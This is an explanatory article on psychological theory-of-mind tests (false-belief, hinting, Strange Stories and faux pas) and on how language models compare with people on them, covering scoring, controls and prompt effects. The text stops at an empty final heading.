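# Faux pas and perspective-taking tests of social-norm sensitivity in language models

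## What do the faux pas, hinting and false-belief tests ask?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, wishes and feelings to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on chimpanzees. Perspective-taking is the narrower skill of working out how a situation looks to someone whose knowledge or feelings differ from one's own. People use it constantly in ordinary conversation. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which compared models with 1,907 people, gives the example of a friend who remarks that it is a bit hot to someone standing beside a closed window. She is politely asking the other person to open it, but a listener who doesn't consider what she wants will hear only a comment on the temperature.

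Psychologists test these abilities by having people read or hear short stories and then answer questions about what a character knows, wants, means or feels. Most of the stories were originally used to test children or clinical patients, and researchers now use them to test language models too. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

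### False-belief stories

In a false-belief story, a character believes something the reader knows is wrong. In the best-known example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the tester asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. A child who answers "the box" has not allowed for this and has reported where the marble is. The test is scored pass or fail. Testers usually also ask where the marble was at the start and where it is now, to check that the child followed the story.

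Five-year-olds pass the test and three-year-olds do not, according to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, an article about the study that brought the Sally-Anne story into autism research. The test is too easy to be informative for older people. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014), in *A new paper and pencil task reveals adult false belief reasoning bias*, attribute this to the format, which allows only two answers. They gave adults a version that measures the answer on a continuous scale and found a bias in their reasoning about false beliefs.

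A second kind of false-belief story uses a mislabelled container. The tester shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is inside. The child says Smarties. The tester opens the tube to show that it holds a pencil, then asks what the child had thought was in it. Bloom and German (2000) note that younger children typically fail to acknowledge their own earlier mistake. The tester can also ask what a friend who has not looked inside will think the tube contains, and the right answer is again Smarties.

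Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, the source of the Smarties task, argued that three-year-olds fail because they lack the concept of a false belief. They tested this idea against three more ordinary explanations: that the children forget essential facts, do not understand the normal expectations that give rise to the mistake, or misread the question. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, later explained the failure by how children recall their own past beliefs. A wrong answer on such a test can have little to do with understanding other minds, and much of the design of the later tests is meant to rule out these other causes.

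Both stories involve first-order questions, which are about what someone believes about the world. A second-order question is about what one person believes about another person's belief. For example, if Sally secretly watches through the keyhole while Anne moves the marble, Sally will look in the box. But the right answer to "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is the basket, because Anne doesn't know that Sally was watching. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen reported in 1989 that autistic children did worse than other children on second-order questions, according to The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism*.

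### Hints, irony and the Strange Stories

Each item in the hinting task is a short everyday scene that ends with a character's indirect remark, and the participant has to say what the character really means. Corcoran, Mercer and Frith (1995) devised the task in *Schizophrenia, symptomatology and social inference* to test a proposal that certain psychotic symptoms reflect a reduced ability to appreciate other people's mental states.

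The friend in the hot room would make a typical item. The tester reads out the scene and asks what she really means. "She wants the window open" earns full marks. If the respondent says only that she feels warm, the tester adds a broader hint, such as her saying that the window isn't locked, and asks what she wants the other person to do. A right answer then earns half marks. The main difference from a false-belief story is that nobody in the scene has to be mistaken about anything. The respondent has to infer a wish, mostly from the remark itself.

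Irony items test whether a respondent can tell if a speaker means what they say. The remark "Well, that was brilliant" is ironic after a dreadful film but sincere after a good one. Strachan and colleagues mixed ironic remarks with sincere ones, so a respondent who called every remark ironic would lose marks.

Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994) cover a wider range of remarks that are not literally true or not straightforwardly meant. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side's tanks are. The soldier expects his captors to assume that he will lie, so he tells them the truth. The respondent must explain why he said it, and a good explanation needs to mention what the soldier thinks his captors will believe. Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999), in *The Strange Stories Test*, gave the stories to adults with autism or Asperger syndrome, which clinicians now diagnose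 as autism. These adults did worse than a comparison group of the same age and IQ, though they performed normally on a control task that involved no mental states. They could give explanations that mentioned mental states, but had difficulty finding ones that fitted the context.

### The faux pas test

Here, a faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses the listener because the speaker did not know or remember something. The *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues, 1999) consists of ten stories that contain a faux pas and ten matching control stories that do not.

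In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains she bought with her mother. Her best friend, Lisa, comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the bedroom. In the matching control story, Michelle has just moved house and put down a new rug, and her best friend, Samantha, says it is just like her own new one. The tester asks the same four questions after each story.

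| Question | Curtains story | Rug story |
|---|---|---|
| Offence question: did someone say something that they should not have said? | Yes | No |
| Identification question: what did they say that they should not have said? | That the curtains were horrible | Skipped after a "no" |
| Comprehension question: what had Jill (or Michelle) just bought? | Curtains | A rug |
| Belief question: did the friend know that the curtains were (or the rug was) new? | No | Yes |

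To understand the curtains story, a reader has to infer that Lisa did not know something and that Jill is hurt, because the text states neither. Jill changes the subject without saying that she minds. The reader has to infer what Lisa knew from her remark, since a person who hopes for new curtains presumably thinks the present ones are old, and from the assumption that a best friend does not mean to be hurtful. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, make the same point about a story in which Richard tells James that he never liked a toy airplane that James had given him. If the reader assumes good intentions, the reasonable interpretation is that Richard has forgotten that the toy came from James.

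So the expected "no" to the belief question is the most likely reading of the curtains story, but it doesn't strictly follow, because Lisa could have known and been rude. Other stories settle the question more firmly. In one, a teacher tells the class that a boy called Simon is seriously ill, and a girl who arrives too late to hear this offers to tell a joke about sick people. The scoring key treats the two stories alike. It has no separate mark for hedging, which means declining to commit to an answer, for example by saying that the story is unclear.

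In the children's version, a child gets one point for a faux pas story only if all four answers are right. Shapira and colleagues cite the norm from the original study, in which children aged 9 to 11 averaged 8.2 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.56. The human baseline at that age is therefore nearly two points below a perfect score.

The *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)* (Stone and Baron-Cohen, 1998) also has ten faux pas stories and ten controls, but with up to eight questions for each. The offence question also covers anything "awkward". Further questions cover who made the remark, why they should not have made it, why they did, what they knew and how the listener felt, followed by two comprehension questions. The wording of the belief question can also differ from the children's version. For the curtains story, adults have to say whether Lisa knew who had bought the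 curtains, while children have to say whether she knew they were new.

Stone and Baron-Cohen score the different abilities separately and advise against relying on a single total. If a respondent gets a comprehension question wrong, the scorer leaves that story out of most of the other scores. For example, one patient with frontal-lobe damage heard a story about a husband planning a surprise party for his wife, Helen. The patient thought the party was for Helen's friend and wondered whether the husband was having an affair with her. The patient had misunderstood the plot, so it would be a mistake to count the answer as a failure to understand Helen's feelings.

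The separate scores also give some evidence that the two inferences are distinct abilities. The question about why the speaker made the remark appears to be the most sensitive to traumatic brain injury. Some patients treat the faux pas as deliberate. In one example, a boy dismisses the other entries in a story competition without knowing that the girl beside him had lost, and one patient thought he was gloating to put her down. But according to the test's instructions, even severely injured patients who missed this question had always answered correctly when asked how the listener felt. This is a clinician's observation in a scoring guide, not a controlled result, but it is a reason to look at each answer separately.

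### What the tests were built to detect, and why they need control stories

The adult test first appeared in a 1998 study by Stone, Baron-Cohen and Robert Knight of how the frontal lobes contribute to theory of mind, and a 2002 study used it with people who had frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease. The children's test was for autism. According to Shapira and colleagues, most clinical tests of theory of mind suit a mental age of four to six, while the faux pas test was meant to pick out Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism in children aged 7 to 11. It is a harder test for people whose difficulties an easier one might miss. (The adult version is loosely modelled on the children's, even though the study of the adults came out a year earlier.)

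In all these settings, the tester wants to know why someone fails and whether someone who passes did so for the right reason. A respondent who says "yes" to every offence question will answer it correctly on all ten faux pas stories, and only the control stories reveal the habit. Control stories also reveal an ignorance bias, a tendency to answer that a character did not know something, whatever the story says. "No" is the right answer to the belief question in every faux pas story, but it is wrong in the control story where Samantha knew that the rug was new.

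Some control stories differ less from their originals than the rug story does from the curtains story. In one faux pas story, a boy at the school sinks says that the new boy looks really weird, unaware that the new boy is in a cubicle and can hear him. In the control, he says the new boy looks cool. The speaker is equally unaware in both stories, but the control remark hurts nobody, so a respondent who looks only for missing knowledge will wrongly report a faux pas. None of the twenty control stories in the two versions of the test has a speaker who knowingly insults someone, so the controls do little to check whether a respondent can tell a faux pas from plain rudeness.

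False-belief tests also have controls. Strachan and colleagues paired their stories with true-belief versions, in which the second character moves a different object and leaves the first one where it was. A respondent who just names the last location mentioned will get these wrong. The Transmitter's article on the 1985 study describes another control, introduced by the psychologist Debbie Zaitchik in 1990, which replaces the belief with a photograph. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the child does not have to imagine anyone's thoughts. If a child passes the photograph task but fails the belief task, the general difficulty of the task is unlikely to be the reason.

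These controls guard against surface cues, features of wording or story pattern that predict the expected answer without any need to track the characters' mental states. A language model's training text may also include the stories themselves, since both versions of the faux pas test are free to download, the adult one with sample answers. Researchers have two main remedies. One is to write novel items, new stories that follow the logic of published ones, so that a model cannot have memorised them. The other is to use altered stories, familiar test stories with a small change that should change the right answer.

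## On which tests do models match or exceed people?

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave three language models and several groups of people the same five tests: false-belief stories, irony items, the hinting task, the Strange Stories and the faux pas test. GPT-4 matched or beat people on all of them except the faux pas test, which the next section covers. Those models are now old, and some 2026 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, get near-perfect scores on similar stories. The comparison is still a good starting point because people and models answered the same items and raters scored both by the same rules.

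### The 2023 battery

GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time, GPT-3.5 was the default model in ChatGPT, and LLaMA2-70B was a Meta model that anyone could download. The GPT models took the tests in April 2023, and LLaMA2 took them in October and November. Each model took each test 15 times, always in a new chat, so it carried nothing over between sessions. Within a session, though, it saw all the items of a test in order and could adapt as it went. About 50 people took each test online and typed their answers into a survey.

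The irony test had 12 items. For the other tests, the researchers added three new false-belief stories to four published ones, six new hints to ten published ones, and four new Strange Stories to eight published ones. The table compares each model with people on the published items, or on all 12 items for irony.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level with people, at ceiling | Level, at ceiling | Level, at ceiling |
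| Irony | Above people (r = 0.32, gap 0.00) | Below (r = 0.64, gap −0.17) | Below (r = 0.70, gap −0.42) |
| Hinting | Above (r = 0.32, gap 0.00) | No clear difference (r = 0.06, gap 0.00) | Below (r = 0.57, gap −0.20) |
| Strange Stories | Above (r = 0.60, gap 0.13) | No clear difference (r = 0.24, gap −0.06) | Below (r = 0.41, gap −0.13) |

The false-belief stories were too easy to reveal differences between test-takers. Even on the new stories, only five people made an error, usually by giving too vague an answer, such as "He'll look in the room". Strachan and colleagues also doubt that the task is equally hard for people and models, because an adult has to set aside their own knowledge of where the object really is, while a model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside.

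The two weaker models made different errors on the irony test. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some of the ironic ones, mostly early in a session. LLaMA2 made mistakes on both kinds, so it was poor at telling them apart.

### What "above people" means near the ceiling

The r in the table is an effect size. Strachan and colleagues ranked the scores of the 15 sessions and the 50 or so people together and tested whether one group tended to rank higher. An r of 0 means that neither group did, and a larger r means that one group outranked the other more consistently. The r can be large even when the two groups' scores are close.

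The gap is almost certainly the typical difference between a model's score and a person's, as a share of full marks. The paper labels it Z, the test statistic from which r is calculated, but a Z of zero cannot produce an r of 0.32. The values also correspond to whole numbers of items or points: 0.17 is two of the 12 irony items, 0.20 is two of the ten hints, and 0.13 is two of the 16 points available on the published Strange Stories.

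If so, GPT-4's typical lead on irony and hinting was zero. Many people must have scored full marks, so GPT-4 could only tie with them. It ranked higher because it missed items less often than people did, and both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). The 15 sessions were all runs of one model, so the test compares that model's consistency with the variation among 50 people. "Above human" here means that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than a group of paid volunteers on questions that most adults get right.

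People scored further below the maximum on the Strange Stories, and GPT-4 outscored them there by about two points out of 16. LLaMA2 trailed people by about two points on these stories and by more on hinting and irony, with a typical gap of five items on irony.

### Novel items and memorisation

A model only repeating remembered answers should do worse on new items than on published ones. None of the three models did worse on the new hints or the new Strange Stories. LLaMA2 scored higher on the new hints, but so did people, which suggests that the new hints were easier.

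This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers found no significant difference between old and new items for GPT-4 on hinting and GPT-3.5 on the Strange Stories, but they had too little data to conclude that there was none. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, were 0.91 and 1.46 respectively, and a value near 1 favours neither. Second, the new items always came last, after the model had answered eight or ten of the same kind in the same chat. Practice could have hidden some drop in performance on the new items, and GPT-3.5's irony answers did improve over a session.

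Newly written stories also follow the pattern of the old ones. Strachan and colleagues consider their new items a convincing control for the hints and the Strange Stories, where the respondent has to compose an explanation. They consider them a weak control for false-belief stories, which all have the same plot. A respondent could pass all of these by naming the place where the returning character originally put the object. The true-belief versions don't rule out this shortcut, because in them the object is still where the character left it.

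Bujka, Lukács and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, approached the same problem by removing clues from some versions of the Strange Stories and adding irrelevant detail to others. They tested GPT-3.5 and four models released in 2024, with 30 Hungarian university students for comparison. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored about as well as the students, and its score did not drop significantly when clues were removed. Google's Gemma 2 also matched the students on the full stories, but its score fell significantly on the reduced ones, as did those of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 3. Adding irrelevant detail made no significant difference for the models or the students. These results pool stories about mental states with control stories about animals and physical events, so the drops reflect weaker inference in general, not only about minds.

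### Two different results on hinting

Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023), in *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, also gave GPT-4 the hinting task, and it scored below the average for healthy people. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, put GPT-4's score at about 67%, compared with about 69% for people with schizophrenia in an earlier study and about 80% for neurotypical adults. By their reading, GPT-4 scored about 100% in the battery and people scored about 90%.

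The two teams tested GPT-4 within months of each other, so a change in the model is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 percentage points. One obvious difference in procedure doesn't explain it either, because Strachan and colleagues dropped the broader second hint and its half marks, which should have lowered their scores rather than raised them.

Stricter marking could explain part of the gap. The original scoring rules left much to the rater's judgement, while the revised rules give full marks only if the answer says that the speaker wants the other character to act. "She feels hot and wants the window open" would not get full marks, because it does not say who should open it. McKemey (2025), in *Comparing the Utility of Scoring Methods for the Hinting Task*, scored the same 173 psychiatric patients both ways. Under the revised rules, their average fell from 16.9 to 15.4 out of 20, or about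 seven percentage points, and the share with perfect scores fell from 13% to 1%. Scores fell most for patients who said little. Chat models usually write at length, so the stricter rules should lower their scores less. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues also scored GPT-3.5 by both sets of rules, and it did badly on both.

The wording of the question seems to matter more. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did no better when given a cue that the character was trying to communicate something, but did better when asked directly about the character's intentions. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 40 to 45% on the standard version and 60 to 80% with extra help, a rise of about the right size to explain the disagreement over GPT-4. A model might restate a remark when asked what the speaker "really means", but correctly name her wish when asked what she wants. The battery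 put a fixed preamble before every item and presented all the hints in one chat, which may have made the expected kind of answer clearer.

Raters also have to decide how to score answers that give several interpretations. GPT-3.5 often gave such answers, with the right interpretation among them. One rater might accept such an answer, and another might reject it because the model didn't choose one interpretation. The task is also an imprecise measure for people. McKemey found that scores on its ten items correlated only weakly with one another (internal consistency was 0.52 under the original rules, and researchers usually want at least 0.70).

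The battery is the better guide to how GPT-4 compares with people, because Strachan and colleagues tested their own human group on the same items and allowed no second attempts. But the hints result may depend on how the question is worded, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 understands hints better than people do.

### The Strange Stories in other studies

GPT-4's strong result on the Strange Stories has held up better. *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio et al., 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 54 typically developing and 51 autistic people on an Italian adaptation with 13 stories. In early 2024, GPT-4 got all 13 right and GPT-3.5 got 11. GPT-4's score was significantly higher than the autistic group's but not significantly different from the typically developing group's. Each model took the test only once, so one mistake would have changed its score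 by almost eight percentage points.

GPT-3.5 failed two stories. In one, a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. GPT-3.5 correctly described this as an attempt to persuade him, but lost the point for hedging. It wrote that nobody could tell whether the woman's statement was true without more details, and went on to discuss spaying and neutering. The other failure was closer to a real error about someone's thoughts. Max is looking for a racket and asks Simon, a notorious liar, who tells him it is under the bed, so Max should look in the cupboard. GPT-3.5's answer noted that Simon might be lying and that Max knew his habits, but still concluded that Max might check under the bed because Simon had mentioned it. Many of the autistic participants also failed these two stories (47% and 39%).

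Both models did worse at naming emotions. Attanasio and colleagues gave them 58 short stories and asked what the main character would feel. GPT-4 got 38 right and GPT-3.5 got 31, even after an extra instruction to be as precise as possible. Both were weak on sadness and anger. Only GPT-3.5 scored significantly below the typical group.

When Holl-Etten and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023, it scored about as well as neurotypical adults on the Social Stories Questionnaire, which is about potentially hurtful remarks, and better than them on the Story Comprehension Test. Across their tests, GPT-4 used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses.

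A model can give a very different answer from a person's and still earn the same marks. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges a Strange Story with two answers, one from a person and one from a model, and asked which was which. They measured the judges' success with d′, which is 0 if judges are guessing and higher the more accurate they are. Over 3,800 people took part across the experiments.

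When asked to pick out the model's answer, people scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When asked to pick out the human answer, they scored 1.10 and 0.27, so they did only a little better than chance with GPT-5. GPT-5 did much better than people when judging its own generation's answers, scoring about 2.0 on both tasks. When GPT-4 was asked to pick out the human answer, it was wrong more often than right because it took the longer answers to be human.

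The models' answers differed from people's mainly in style. GPT-4's were longer and more repetitive and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's were closer to people's in length, and punctuation and typing errors became more useful for telling the two apart. A simple statistical model using such features could still distinguish GPT-5's answers from people's 93% of the time, down from 98% for GPT-4.

A Strange Stories answer earns two points for a full explanation and one for a partial one, so a person who understands the story but types a short reply can lose a point. McKemey found this kind of penalty for brevity under the revised hinting rules. Some of GPT-4's two-point lead in the battery may therefore come from thoroughness, and comparing answers of similar length would show how much.

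### Beliefs about beliefs

A longer answer cannot raise a model's score on a true-or-false question. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) used this format in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* to test how many layers of mental states a model can follow. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about what the characters thought or felt and ten about plain facts. More than 29,000 people in the United Kingdom each judged one statement. For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word and counted the more likely one as the answer, so a model could not hedge.

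The researchers count the respondent's own thought as an order. They call "I think that Sally believes the marble is in the basket" second-order, while in most false-belief research a question about what Sally believes is first-order. Their sixth order is therefore the fifth by the usual count. The table gives the percentage of statements about mental states that each got right.

| Order, by their count | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
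|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 54 |
| 3 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 52 |
| 4 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 59 | 57 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 59 |
| 6 | 82 | 93 | 71 | 57 | 41 |
| All | 90 | 89 | 84 | 59 | 52 |

Overall, GPT-4, tested in January 2024, performed as well as people. Google's Flan-PaLM, tested in February 2023, did slightly but significantly worse. An older Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to every statement and so got half of them right.

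For the human column, Street and colleagues took the answer that most people gave to each statement and marked it right or wrong. If 60% of people judged a statement correctly, it counted as fully correct. The column therefore doesn't show how well an average person did. Where most people were right, the majority vote hides individual mistakes, so matching the human score on those statements was harder for GPT-4 than matching one typical adult.

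The paper's abstract says that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order. The 2026 journal version repeats this, but both versions report that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers presented each order's 14 statements in four slightly different ways, for a total of 56 answers. At the sixth order, GPT-4 got 52 right and people got 46. The only significant difference was at the fifth order, where people got 55 right and GPT-4 got 46. GPT-4 also did worse at the fourth order than at the sixth, which is odd if extra layers make a statement harder. Street and colleagues found nothing unusual in the fourth-order statements, but with so few statements, a couple of awkward ones could produce the dip.

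People and GPT-4 both did worse on statements about minds than on factual statements matched for length and complexity, and by similar amounts (90% against 98% for people, and 89% against 94% for GPT-4). This makes it less likely that GPT-4 was just good at parsing long sentences. Swapping "true or false" for "false or true" in the question did not change the share of statements that GPT-4 called true. It did change the share for GPT-3.5 and PaLM, as one would expect if they were partly guessing.

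Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training to follow instructions. It scored 84%, while PaLM scored 59%. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 11 models from 2023. Its tests included Sally-Anne stories and the Strange Stories, in original and rewritten versions. GPT models trained to follow instructions often beat children aged 7 to 10, while models without this training mostly failed.

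Van Dijk's explanation is that instruction training rewards cooperative communication, which takes the other person and the context into account. A simpler possibility is that this training teaches a model to answer the question it is asked. Van Dijk and his co-authors tried to allow for this by rewriting the questions as sentences for the models without instruction training to complete. In the Sally-Anne stories, they also supplied the right answer before asking for the reason behind it, and most of these models still failed.

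## How well do models recognise a faux pas?

GPT-4's published scores on faux pas stories range from 27% to 92%, although all come from 2023 versions. Much of the spread comes from how researchers worded the questions and marked the answers.

### The children's test, with all four answers required

Shapira and colleagues tested 14 language models in the first months after ChatGPT's release, using the ten faux pas stories and ten control stories of the children's test. As with children, a model passed a story only if it got all four questions right. The researchers told the models to answer without explanations and, if in doubt, to give the most probable answer. Eight of the models, including GPT-2 and the smaller versions of Google's T5, passed none of the faux pas stories. The table shows how many stories out of ten the other six passed. Flan-T5 is T5 with further training to follow instructions.

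| Model | Offence question | Identification | Comprehension | Belief question | All four | Offence question, control stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The best models passed four of the ten stories and ChatGPT passed three, while children aged 9 to 11 pass about eight. The researchers acknowledge that ten stories are too few to rank the models, but every model scored far below the children.

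The two models in the bottom rows did best on the offence question only because they answered "yes" nearly every time, including on all ten control stories. ChatGPT and GPT-3 never reported an offence in a control story, but they missed four or five of the real offences.

Counting a story as passed only when all four answers are right gives a middling model a very low score. ChatGPT scored between 60% and 100% on the individual questions. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the stories, it would have got all four answers right on 29% of them, close to the 30% it achieved. But children were scored by the same rule and passed 82% of the stories, so they must have got each question right at least 82% of the time. ChatGPT did that only on the comprehension question.

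Every model in the table except ChatGPT failed all ten control stories, partly because of how the test was given. Testers skip the identification question after a "no" to the offence question, but the models were asked it anyway. Those that failed all ten picked out a harmless sentence or made one up, sometimes after correctly answering "no". ChatGPT replied that nothing in the story seemed inappropriate, and it passed nine controls. Later tests showed that it passed them because it had the chat history, which helped it stay consistent with its earlier answers.

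### Fluent answers and weak stories

Shapira and colleagues first asked the offence question on its own and let the models reply at length. They were looking for the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to read understanding into a machine's fluent replies, named after a simple 1960s chatbot. All 20 of ChatGPT's replies were coherent and persuasively detailed, and 18 contained the right answer, but all 20 hedged with phrases such as "difficult to say for sure". A reader who already knew the right answer could find it in the reply and give the model credit.

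The scores only partly support this worry. When ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, it still got the offence question right on 16 of the 20 stories, and GPT-3's score fell from 16 to 15. ChatGPT's low total comes mainly from its mistakes on the other questions and from the rule that a story counts only if all four answers are right. The open replies were misleading mostly because a good answer to one question is weak evidence of good answers to the other three.

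The researchers also asked four models to write stories. The instructions defined a faux pas, gave two examples with their controls, warned of common pitfalls and asked for 20 new stories. ChatGPT wrote eight faux pas stories, but all of them stated what the speaker did not know. One explained that the speaker had not realised a woman was among the guests at the dinner party. The clinical stories usually leave the reader to infer this ignorance. When the researchers asked for a version that only implied it, ChatGPT either returned the same story or deleted the explanation, so that the reader no longer knew the woman was there either.

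GPT-3 did worse. It wrote ten coherent stories, but none contained a faux pas. In one, Emily says she can't afford a dress, and Sara tells her not to worry because her parents are rich. Emily is then embarrassed because she had forgotten this. Sara's remark is a little rude, but she doesn't make it out of ignorance, and Emily's reaction makes no sense. One of the two Flan-T5 models barely managed to write stories, and the other failed completely. Writing a good faux pas story means controlling what the speaker, the listener and the reader each know, which is harder than answering questions about a finished story.

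### A larger set of stories

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on FauxPas-EAI, a set of 22 faux pas stories and 22 controls. Experts wrote most of the stories and corrected a few that ChatGPT had drafted. In one story, two executives come out of a job interview and one of them remarks that the candidate could have asked for much more money, not noticing that he is sitting on a couch in the lobby.

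GPT-4 answered 74% of the individual questions correctly, but got all four right on only 27% of the stories. GPT-3.5 scored 73% and 25%, and a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer scored 55% and 30%. The paper emphasises the whole-story comparison with the baseline, but with 44 stories the difference between 27% and 30% is a single story. The control stories again came with all four questions, including one about a remark that nobody made, and the models may have failed many control stories because of that question.

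### The belief question alone

Strachan and colleagues also asked all four questions, but their main analysis scored only the belief question and gave no credit for a hedged answer. Under this rule, GPT-4 scored well below people, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on the other tests, scored above them. The table gives the typical gap between each model and people, in percentage points, under this rule and the all-four rule. All the gaps were statistically significant.

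| Model | Belief question only | All four questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 below | 27 below |
| GPT-3.5 | 80 below | 67 below |
| LLaMA2-70B | 10 above | 13 above |

LLaMA2-70B got full marks in 14 of its 15 sessions, and GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on every story but one. Both GPT models correctly answered that the listener would feel hurt. Nearly all their mistakes on the belief question were answers that the story did not make clear whether the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

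Results were similar on newly written stories. People did slightly better on these than on the published ones, GPT-3.5 did worse, and the other two models showed no clear difference. Strachan and colleagues doubt that GPT-3.5's drop means it had seen the published stories before, because it did so badly on those too.

The GPT models look closer to people under the all-four rule only because people's scores fell. Strachan and colleagues traced the fall to the offence question, which a sizeable minority of people took to be about blame. One type of answer was "no he didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know". These people had understood the faux pas. They could often point to the hurtful remark when asked, and they reliably recognised that the speaker was unaware. (The all-four gaps are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they seem to include five new stories as well as the ten published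 ones. The two columns are therefore only roughly comparable.)

The researchers also tried a more generous scoring rule that gave credit to any answer that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, such as "she might not have remembered, or she might have". The GPT models' scores rose only slightly, which suggests that most of their failed answers had called the story unclear without mentioning that the speaker might not have known.

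One story has two defensible answers. Alice tells Emma that she is sorry about Emma's story, and Emma, who has not heard that she lost the competition, asks what Alice means. The test asks whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. The raters accepted both yes and no, because Alice did not realise this when she spoke but presumably did a moment later. This was the first story in the test, and it is probably the one on which GPT-3.5 did well. GPT-3.5 scored worse on later stories when they came in the standard order, but not when the researchers shuffled them.

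### Why did GPT-4 score 92% on the adult test?

Holl-Etten and colleagues gave the adult version of the faux pas test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023, ten times in English and ten times in German. They scored six of the eight questions per story and used the two factual ones as a check. They left out one of the ten faux pas stories because responses were missing.

GPT-4 earned 92% of the points in both English and German. GPT-3.5 earned 84% in English and 80% in German. For comparison, Holl-Etten and colleagues took human scores from an earlier study, in which 59 neurotypical adults averaged 95% and 59 adults with mild autistic traits averaged 89%.

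The table shows this result alongside the two earlier GPT-4 results. The middle row uses Holl-Etten and colleagues' approximate reading of the battery's scores.

| Test | Instruction to the model | What earns credit | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FauxPas-EAI, 2023 | Give the most probable answer | A story with all four answers right | 27% | Not tested |
| Children's test, Strachan and colleagues | None about choosing an answer | A firm "no" to the belief question | About 60% | About 90% |
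| Adult test, Holl-Etten and colleagues | Choose the single most likely answer and take the characters' perspective | Each right answer to six questions | 92% | 95% |

Holl-Etten and colleagues suggest that their scores may have been so much higher than the battery's because of their prompt, their different questions, their more lenient treatment of hedging, and a later version of GPT-4. The prompt is a strong candidate because an instruction to choose the most likely answer discourages the reply "it is unclear", which accounted for nearly all the GPT models' mistakes in the battery. The battery's prompt told the model only that someone in the story would say or do something and that a question would follow. ChatGPT's results also support this explanation. It got the belief question right on seven of the ten children's stories when Shapira and colleagues asked for the most probable answer,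 while GPT-3.5 scored near zero in the battery without that instruction.

The scoring could explain just as much. Each story was worth six points, so a model that failed every belief question but got everything else right would still have scored 83%. GPT-4 lost an average of 4.4 out of 54 points per English run. If it lost them all on the belief question, it failed that question on about half of the nine stories, which is no better than in the battery.

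The scores for individual stories are consistent with this but do not prove it. On the story labelled "Apartment", apparently the one about Jill's curtains, GPT-4 earned 50 of 60 points in each language, as if it had missed one question in each of the ten runs. It got full marks on two other stories in both languages, so it must have answered some belief questions correctly. The paper gives only story totals, and separate scores for the belief question would show whether GPT-4 had done better at inferring what the speaker knew.

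The lenient treatment of hedging probably mattered less by itself, since the battery's scores barely changed under a more generous rule, but it may have mattered in combination with the prompt. A model that has to choose might reply "she probably didn't know", which hedges but still commits to an answer. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave such answers the point and counted the hedging words separately. GPT-4 used those words in 42% of its German answers and about 36% of its English ones, despite the instruction to choose. In the team's earlier research with a different set of stories, people used them in about 6% of answers.

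A later version of GPT-4 may also have been better at the task, and nothing in the study rules this out.

### Blatant and subtle remarks

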